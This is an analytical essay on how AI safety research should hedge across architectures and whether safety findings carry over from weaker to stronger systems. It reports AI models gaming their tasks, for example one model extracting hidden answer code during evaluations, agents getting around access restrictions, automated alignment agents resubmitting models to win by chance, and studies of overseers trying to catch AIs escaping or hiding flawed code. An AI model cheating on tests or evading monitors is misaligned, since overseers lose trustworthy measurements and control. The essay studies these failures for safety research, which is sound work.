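He thinks the most important difference is where competent behaviour comes from. A language model writes a clever step in a plan mainly because a person would write something like it in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI takes the same step because it is part of a plan the AGI wants to carry out. What the AGI wants ultimately depends on its rewards.

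*Foom & Doom 2* uses invented figures for a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. An untrained network might have a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance of producing the proof. Training on human text raises this to 0.1%, and two later stages of reinforcement learning raise it to 1% and then 30%. The later stages make success 300 times as likely, which matters to anyone who wants the proof. But measured in powers of ten, about 95% of the improvement comes from learning to predict what people write.

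Byrnes thinks that a system that imitates human behaviour also picks up human desires and habits. A system that learned only through rewards would instead treat its observations of people as information. He imagines someone with no social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing gets people ice cream, but has no wish to join the queue without already liking ice cream. Similarly, a brain-like AGI could learn that kindness makes people cooperate and still not care about anyone.

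This is why he thinks evidence from language models is misleading. He accepts that a well-behaved current model usually isn't hiding a ruthless plan. If a brain-like AGI behaved equally well, he would assume it was pretending, unless researchers had already invented new alignment methods. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* similarly accepts that language models contain no hidden plotter, and concludes that they lack something AGI would need.

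Byrnes agrees with the first step of the argument for architecture-spanning work. He expects specification gaming to become a serious problem again, because programmers would have to write a brain-like AGI's reward function in code, which isn't interpreted with common sense the way an English instruction can be. He rejects much of the second step, because imitation, which now keeps the problem manageable, would be gone. He also doubts that amplified oversight would help. He is just as pessimistic about asking the new AIs to do alignment research, since he thinks any AI able to contribute would find inventing superintelligence easier.

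His own research is specific to the new paradigm. He wants to find a reward function that would make kindness and obeying norms rewarding in themselves, as human social instincts do. He says researchers have to do this work before the paradigm seems relevant to AGI, because getting from there to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. They can begin by studying brains. He hopes the people trying to reproduce the cortex's learning algorithm keep failing until someone has a better plan for making the result safe.

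In the worked example, Byrnes would probably dispute the spanning project's payoff of 6 if developers replace transformers. If the true figure is 2, the project's expected payoff becomes 2 + 5*p*. It then beats the transformer-specific project only when *p* is below 0.25 and the replacement-specific one only when *p* is above 0.5, so it is never the best choice. A group that justifies a spanning project by its uncertainty about the future would still have to show that its methods work on an AI that doesn't learn by imitating people.

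Byrnes's case depends on predictions that he mostly doesn't defend in these two essays, including that language models won't scale to superintelligence. Language models haven't yet built a billion-dollar company alone, which fits his view but also fits the view that they need more time. The difference in training is also a matter of degree. He suspects that reinforcement learning has already made language models more inclined to lie and cheat, and he would worry more if developers relied on it more heavily. A transformer trained mostly by reinforcement learning might have many of the faults he expects in brain-like AGI, while a new kind of network trained on human text might not. A group estimating *p* should therefore pay at least as much attention to how developers train future systems as to whether those systems are transformers.

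One commenter on the first essay argued that developers can mix imitation with reinforcement learning in practically every paradigm, and that even a brain-like AI would probably perform better with a lot of imitation. If developers built it that way, some of the safety methods developed for language models might carry over, though how many would depend on how reinforcement learning changed the imitated behaviour.

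### LeCun and the case for other designs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also expects better designs than today's language models, but he doesn't share Byrnes's focus on the brain's reward system. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues against AGI as a goal because human intelligence is itself specialised. It proposes aiming for AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and can also do things people can't.

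The paper's technical argument is more relevant to choosing safety research. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the paper favours systems that learn models of the world from raw data over autoregressive language models, which generate text one piece at a time. It claims that errors in autoregressive models grow exponentially with prediction length. In a simple version of this argument, each step has an independent chance *e* of going irreversibly wrong, so the chance of still being right after *n* steps is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 1% chance of error per step, that is about 37% after 100 steps and under 1% after 500.

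The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. A model that runs its code, notices a mistake and tries again can recover, so its errors aren't irreversible. The argument gives developers a reason to look for other designs, but it doesn't show that language models will fail at long tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also want AI researchers to pursue more varied designs, complaining that "homogeneity kills research". If the field follows their advice, several architectures might be in use at once. In the worked example, *p* could then represent the transformers' share of the systems that need protection, and a spanning project would cover both groups without anyone having to predict which architecture will dominate. Their proposal to judge AI by how quickly and reliably it acquires new abilities could also help safety evaluators, who could apply that measure to almost any architecture.

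Byrnes would be wary of this kind of work, however. He thinks nearly everyone he knows of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the research in safety-sounding terms such as "adaptability". He considers them sincere but mistaken, and their research the most dangerous in the field. Even if LeCun and his colleagues are right about the technology, their success could make safety methods for the new designs more urgent.

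### Prosaic alignment and the charge of abstraction

Paul Christiano's work on prosaic alignment gives a partial answer to Byrnes. According to AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, this research assumes that developers will build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. Researchers can therefore test their proposals on existing AI. One proposal is debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them.

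Prosaic alignment is a bet that current techniques will lead to AGI, so it doesn't show that the algorithm is unimportant. It does give researchers something definite to prepare for, and a field that didn't work on known algorithms would be unprepared if they turned out to be enough. Byrnes accepts this and says he doesn't want to discourage planning for language models that reach superintelligence. He objects more to the balance of effort, because he estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. One group could respond by funding a neglected project without deciding that everyone else is wrong.

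Prosaic alignment was also originally closer to Byrnes's fears than the later focus on chatbots suggests. In 2016, Christiano thought developers would most likely train prosaic AGI with reinforcement learning. He imagined an AI running an organisation to maximise profit, which might outcompete human companies but might also manipulate governments and extort people. Research on how to direct such a system would also be useful for brain-like AGI, provided the method didn't rely on imitation.

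Christiano's later work moved further from the details of current models. In his *AMA*, he wrote that he left OpenAI largely to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions in alignment. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* describes a later project, a new kind of proof system that might help with alignment by explaining a model's behaviour. If it succeeded, it could presumably explain networks other than transformers, but someone would still have to turn the theory into a tool that works on very large networks.

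Critics can reasonably object that work meant to cover every architecture is often too abstract to protect anyone from a particular AI. Shah and colleagues recognise that some approaches might offer more general theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time, while rougher, more empirical ones are available sooner. Because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, they favour methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training and deployment.

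The worked example shows how much payoff a spanning project can lose to abstraction and still be worth choosing. If a group could divide its money evenly between the two specific projects, and each project's payoff was proportional to its funding, it would get a payoff of 5 whatever happened to transformers. A spanning project that paid 5 or less in both cases would never be better than this. The spanning project's original payoffs were 7 and 6. If abstraction reduced both by more than about 22%, there would be no probability at which the project was the best choice. A general theory that takes decades to become a usable method could easily lose more than that.

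But some methods that work across architectures are concrete. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and propose treating an AI as an untrusted insider, who might do harm with whatever access the developer grants. Developers can restrict a program's access to the internet or to its own parameters without knowing which algorithm it uses, and they can monitor what it does to other systems. A more capable AI may find a way around these restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. That limits how far the methods carry over to stronger systems, but it doesn't make them more dependent on transformers.

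Researchers can also make claims about other architectures more concrete by testing their methods on two very different kinds of existing AI. If a method for preventing specification gaming works on both a language model and a game-playing system like MuZero, it is more likely to survive a change of algorithm. If it works only on the language model, the researchers have learned with fairly little effort that it probably depends on imitation, and they can count the project as specific to the current approach.

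## Whether general ability arrives as a sudden step

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on general capabilities improving without a sudden jump. Most people who draw a sharp line between AGI and weaker AI expect a jump of some kind. Such a jump would leave researchers with fewer intermediate systems to practise on.

People who expect a sudden step don't all expect the same kind. Ruthenis predicts a step in mechanism, in which a general planning algorithm forms inside a network, perhaps while the network's behaviour changes little. Soares's sharp left turn is a step in ability, so it should show up in test scores, though possibly too late. People who expect steady growth, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, also expect uneven results, so a sudden gain on nearly every task at once would surprise them, but a sudden gain on one kind of task would not. Shah and colleagues recognise that progress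 can also be fast in calendar time without any such jump.

### The Epoch index

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining scores from many benchmarks. The index can compare models from different years, which a single benchmark can't do once every new model gets nearly full marks. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

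GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. Ordinary language models improved by 6 points a year, but the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the trend changed in April 2024 and that progress became 90% faster.

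The arrival of reasoning models is the closest thing to a step in this series. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, up from the previous record of 130. At the old rate, that gain would have taken more than a year, which supports Byrnes's general point that a change of algorithm can matter a great deal. But the gain was less than 7 of the roughly 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and the record has risen at a nearly constant rate since then.

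Astra fit the existing trend. When OpenAI launched it on September 3, Epoch's trend line stood at 165.3, and Epoch expected the next record to fall between 162.0 and 170.8 with 90% probability. Epoch's page on the model gives it 167, about six weeks ahead of the trend. By this measure, Astra was a fairly ordinary new leader, although OpenAI's president used it to welcome reporters to the AGI era. The lead now changes often. The Decoder counts 17 changes since February 2024, with smaller jumps than when GPT-4 or the first reasoning models appeared.

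A combined index can hide a jump in one ability, because the other benchmarks dilute it. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

Progress at Anthropic may have accelerated more recently. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no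 ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. If the acceleration is real, it is faster growth rather than a sudden jump, though growth that kept accelerating could eventually leave researchers with just as little time.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures progress in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. To estimate it, METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then ran each model about eight times on each task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50%.

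*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

The Opus reading isn't good evidence of a jump, even though it was double that of the previous leader, released only two months earlier. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. The confidence interval for its reading ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's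 cheating. So for much of 2026, METR could hardly have used its measurements to distinguish a step from steady growth.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses a new test suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is very fast, but it continues the exponential trend.

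In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. The data are therefore better evidence of steady growth than of what any one model can do.

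They also mostly cover tasks that software can mark. METR's update included work that needs judgement, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

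Real work shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than METR's trend would suggest. OpenAI's figures are the company's own estimates, and its tasks differ from METR's, but the figures fit steady, uneven growth much better than a sudden step to general ability, since the agents still failed about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

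### The leap on ARC-AGI-3

The best public evidence for a sudden step comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from ARC Prize. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out both by exploring, then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, the best AI score was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the same test software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

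There were intermediate scores, though. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The two models were almost level on the Epoch index, at 161.1 and 161.6, so the difference between them on the games came from something much narrower than general ability.

Part of it may have been how well each model worked with the test software. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which produced all the scores above, gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra's better-known score of 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work.

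Both tests are legitimate, but comparing 99.9% with the earlier scores mixes the effect of a better model with that of better software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, made this mistake by setting Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best Standard score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July how much the same kind of change helped its earlier models. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is roughly right, an older model could already solve these games, and the standard software kept its score from showing this.

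One of ARC Prize's findings does look more like a step. It found a "binary-like pattern", in which a leading model that understands a game's mechanics usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Understanding of a single game may therefore arrive all at once. This doesn't mean that the ability to understand new games did too, because scores rose through 7.8% and 30.2% to 62.7% over successive models.

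### How steady progress can look sudden

A test score can jump sharply without a large jump in the underlying ability. Suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, and its errors on different steps are independent. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.90<sup>50</sup>). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time.

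| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

A nine-point improvement in single-step reliability would look much larger to someone who tested only the 50-step task, where the model would go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Goldfeder and colleagues used the same arithmetic to argue that language models fail at long tasks, but here the error rate is falling.

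It also suggests why time horizons might grow exponentially. A model with a 0.90 chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row, while one with a 0.99 chance can manage about 69. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task roughly ten times as long, so if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Real agents can also repair some mistakes, and then the relevant error rate counts only the mistakes they fail to repair. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

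The choice of scale can also create or move a jump. The best Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about 30 percentage points between March and Opus 5, and by another 33 with Astra. The odds of success rose about 86-fold in the first step and only fourfold in the second, so by that measure the larger jump came before Astra. METR's time-horizon scale has a similar problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder.

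Outsiders also see only the models that companies release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models that METR examined rule this out because they show a steeper trend. Averaging over many models could lead to the opposite mistake by hiding a real jump in one of them.

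### The argument over emergent abilities

Researchers had an earlier version of this dispute over "emergent abilities", which Jason Wei and colleagues defined in 2022 as abilities "not present in smaller models" but present in larger ones (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). On some tasks, models scored no better than random guessing until they reached a certain size, and larger ones did far better. This seemed to mean that nobody could predict the next model's abilities by extrapolating from earlier models.

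Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an artifact of the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appeared with all-or-nothing measures, such as whether an answer exactly matched the correct one, while the probability that a model gave to the correct text improved smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this. An AI model has an underlying score *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is its scale, and it passes a test whenever *z* exceeds a threshold *τ*. The score rises gradually with scale, but the test result switches from fail to pass when the score crosses the threshold.

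Schaeffer's argument convincingly explains what causes many of the jumps, but it is less reassuring about their consequences, because some tasks are all-or-nothing. A cyberattack that could shut down a hospital may accomplish nothing if one of its 50 steps fails. Developers could prepare for these jumps if they knew which abilities appear at which level of the smooth measure, but usually they don't. In November 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text. Yudkowsky responded that nobody on earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

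Those figures also show that a single smooth measure may capture little. They barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on the Epoch index. Mowshowitz attributes the difference almost entirely to later stages of training, including the shift to reasoning models.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds that researchers use "emergence" both for sudden jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. These are different claims, since a model could acquire an untrained ability gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claimed jump is stronger evidence if it persists when researchers change the metric, the selection of test questions and the prompt, and if they can also find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

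### A step that the scores could miss

None of the broad measures shows general ability arriving in a single jump. This is reasonably good evidence against a sudden step in behaviour so far, at least on tasks that are easy to mark. It is much weaker evidence against Ruthenis's view, because scores could keep rising smoothly while the mechanism he describes forms.

Networks can also change abruptly inside while the usual curves of prediction error stay smooth, so a smooth curve isn't proof of gradual change. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked the words a small model produced during training and found that its vocabulary reorganised abruptly at a point where the error curves showed no break. This was a tiny model learning to spell, so we can infer little from it about general intelligence.

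Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what Ruthenis had in mind, the immediate use of newly built concepts. Unlike the tic-tac-toe player in his example, Astra had to discover the rules. It then invented a compact notation for each game's objects and mechanics and used it to plan long sequences of moves. In 2023, Ruthenis thought language models couldn't do this kind of thing. Either a model has since crossed his line, with no obvious effect on the Epoch index, or a large enough stock of old modules can do more than he expected.

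Researchers could try to tell these apart by saving copies of a model throughout its training and testing each copy on newly invented concepts from many unrelated subjects. The questions should need only one or two steps, because a long chain of steps could produce a false jump. Ruthenis's view would gain support if the copies improved abruptly in every subject at the same point in training and researchers found one component responsible. Disabling that component should destroy the model's ability to use new concepts in every subject but leave its familiar skills mostly intact. It would be strong evidence against a single hidden step if the ability instead grew at different times in different subjects and depended on many separate parts of the network. Researchers would need to search inside the network even if the test scores rose smoothly, because on his account the component could exist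 for some time before it affected them.

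## Whether findings from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

Safety findings could stop holding at some point even if AI improves without any jump. Ruthenis and Byrnes expect much of what researchers learn from today's language models to fail on AGI. Google DeepMind's plan, however, depends on carry-over, meaning that a method or finding from one system still holds for a stronger or differently built one. Its researchers want to test methods on one generation of models and use them on the next.

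A problem, a method and a measurement can each fail to carry over to a stronger system, even if the others do. Suppose a group finds that a small model cheats on programming tasks, trains it to stop, and confirms the improvement with a test. A stronger model might never cheat, in which case the problem no longer exists. It might keep cheating after the same training. Or it might cheat only when nobody is testing it, so the group sees a perfect score and concludes that the training worked. A failed measurement is the most dangerous of these because the group may not find out, and it creates the false sense of security that Critch and Krueger warned about in ARCHES.

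### Problems

Specification gaming is the clearest example of a problem that has carried over from weaker systems to stronger ones. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a small reinforcement-learning agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle through the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

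In June 2026, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol doing the same kind of thing on its software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

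METR normally scores cheating attempts as failures. It also tried two other ways of treating them, and the estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon were very different:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that METR particularly needed. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

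Developers trained both Sol and the boat-racing agent to raise a score, but the two systems have little else in common. The boat-racing agent played a single game, while Sol learned from an enormous amount of text and can write software. Specification gaming therefore persisted through large changes in both strength and architecture, as the argument for architecture-spanning work predicts. A group that chose to study it in 2016 had picked a lasting problem, but would have had more trouble predicting how often it would occur, partly because, in METR's view, the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how much a model cheats.

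A stronger model doesn't necessarily game its tasks more. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond its authorised target about half the time without its usual safeguards, while the more capable Astra never did. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI credits improvements throughout Astra's training, from the choice of initial training text to the grading of its behaviour during reinforcement learning. If OpenAI is right, training affected this behaviour more than strength did. None of these results identifies a level of ability at which specification gaming begins or ends.

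### Methods

Learning from human preferences has carried over from weaker systems to much stronger ones. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used it to train agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that showed better behaviour. The researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then trained the agent to score well according to the reward model.

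Developers now do much the same with language models, using written answers in place of video clips. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. The method had kept working despite changes in network, task and scale. But it depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad, and Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, expected this to become a problem. For example, if a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people couldn't reliably judge whether it was safe to run.

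#### Weak supervisors and strong students

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers.

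Let *W* be the weak supervisor's accuracy, *S* the strong model's accuracy when trained on the supervisor's answers, and *C* its accuracy when trained on correct answers. Training on the supervisor's answers recovers (*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*) of the performance gap. For example, if *W* is 60%, *S* is 75% and *C* is 90%, the strong model recovers half the gap. If it only copied the supervisor's answers, it would recover none.

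The strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task:

| Task | Share of gap recovered | As the strong model grew |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest models | share rose |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some closer matches | share fell |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | share stayed low |

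All the models had the same general architecture as GPT-4 and learned from the same original data, but the computing power used to train them differed by a factor of up to ten million. The differences within each task are therefore mainly effects of strength. In chess, supervision gradually became less effective as the gap widened, while on the language questions it became more effective as the strong model grew. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Results were worst for predicting human preferences, the task closest to how developers align chatbots.

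Burns and colleagues also found ways to improve the results. On the language questions, they rewarded the strong model for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, results improved when each model taught a slightly stronger one, with two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest. This helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with human preferences.

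The experiment may make the real problem look easier than it is. The strong models had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks well, so they already had the knowledge needed to produce the right answers. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit because nobody has written it down. The strong models were also bad at imitating the small models' mistakes, and larger strong models copied fewer of them. A future model trained on a great deal of text about people might predict and imitate human mistakes much more easily.

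*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a later theoretical paper from 2025, derives bounds on the strong model's error and finds that the main limits are the supervisor's quality and the training objective. For tasks with numerical answers, it proves that under certain assumptions the strong model outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree, so the strong model can only do better if it doesn't copy its supervisor completely. This fits the results of Burns and colleagues, whose strong models often improved at first when the gap between the models was large, then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors.

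#### Oversight as the gap widens

People can also use AI to help them supervise AI. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people working without it. The result was hopeful, but it did not show what would happen as the AI became stronger than its supervisor.

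Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play games in which one model acted as the overseer and the other tried to defeat it. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a secret enemy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario.

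The researchers gave each model a separate Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>). Equal ratings give it a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it about 9%. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking based on people's votes between chatbot answers.

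"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed when the AI is 400 Elo points above its original overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate models, each of which oversees the next one up. Even so, the estimated success rate is only 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. It is 51.7% in Debate, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The estimates are lower still for stronger AIs.

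Overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in all four games except Backdoor Code. Suppose an overseer gains half a point of skill for each point of general ability and its opponent gains a full point. If they start level and both improve by 400 general points, the opponent leads by 200 points and the overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. After both improve by another 400, it is 9%, so the method gets steadily less reliable without either model crossing a capability threshold.

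The model that Engels and colleagues use allows for thresholds. A system needs some minimum ability to play a game, and above a higher level, more ability may not help. These thresholds differ between games, so none of them is a boundary between AGI and weaker AI. The forecasts assume that no system reaches the upper threshold.

They also assume that trends among existing models will continue, so the prediction that oversight will fail is itself based on results from weaker systems. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their programs worked, but their working programs were no better at deceiving the overseer. This advantage would presumably disappear once every model could write working programs, which would make the forecast for this game too pessimistic. On the other hand, the models were playing a role that researchers had given them, and a model that was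 really trying to escape might behave differently.

#### Automated alignment research

Anthropic tested a more practical kind of carry-over in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, specification gaming and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. The agents searched the literature, wrote training programs and tried to improve each model's scores on several benchmarks at once. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on a single chip, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

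The researchers kept one benchmark for each kind of behaviour hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the best method did better than no extra training. The improvements persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Optimising for only one benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalised. A group that wants its results to carry over should therefore test a behaviour in several ways, even before it tries a larger model.

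The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had proposed ideas for. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After Sonnet had worked for about 60 hours and made more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 examples.

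However, the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace of the leading models, that gap is roughly seven weeks of progress. The early version of Opus had also received some alignment-related training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the part of training that Byrnes expects to cause the most trouble.

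The automated researchers also engaged in specification gaming. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance, and only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its task. Chen and colleagues note that their agents made little effort to avoid detection, so the same checks might miss more cheating by a different agent.

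Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research, unlike work on problems with existing benchmarks, involves vague questions whose answers people can't easily check. They worry that an AI without any bad intentions could still produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs would notice. Developers would then be confident that the next model was safe when it wasn't. A method could therefore work on measurable problems with models of every size and still fail on problems researchers can't measure.

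### Measurements

METR's test of Sol is an example of a measurement failing because a problem, in this case cheating, persisted. METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and had found no change in that model's architecture or training incentives that significantly increased the risks it was studying. Sol's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which METR doesn't attribute to a new architecture. Under METR's usual scoring rule, Sol's horizon was still below 16 hours, the level above which METR considers its tasks unreliable, so cheating undermined the measurement before the tasks clearly became too easy.

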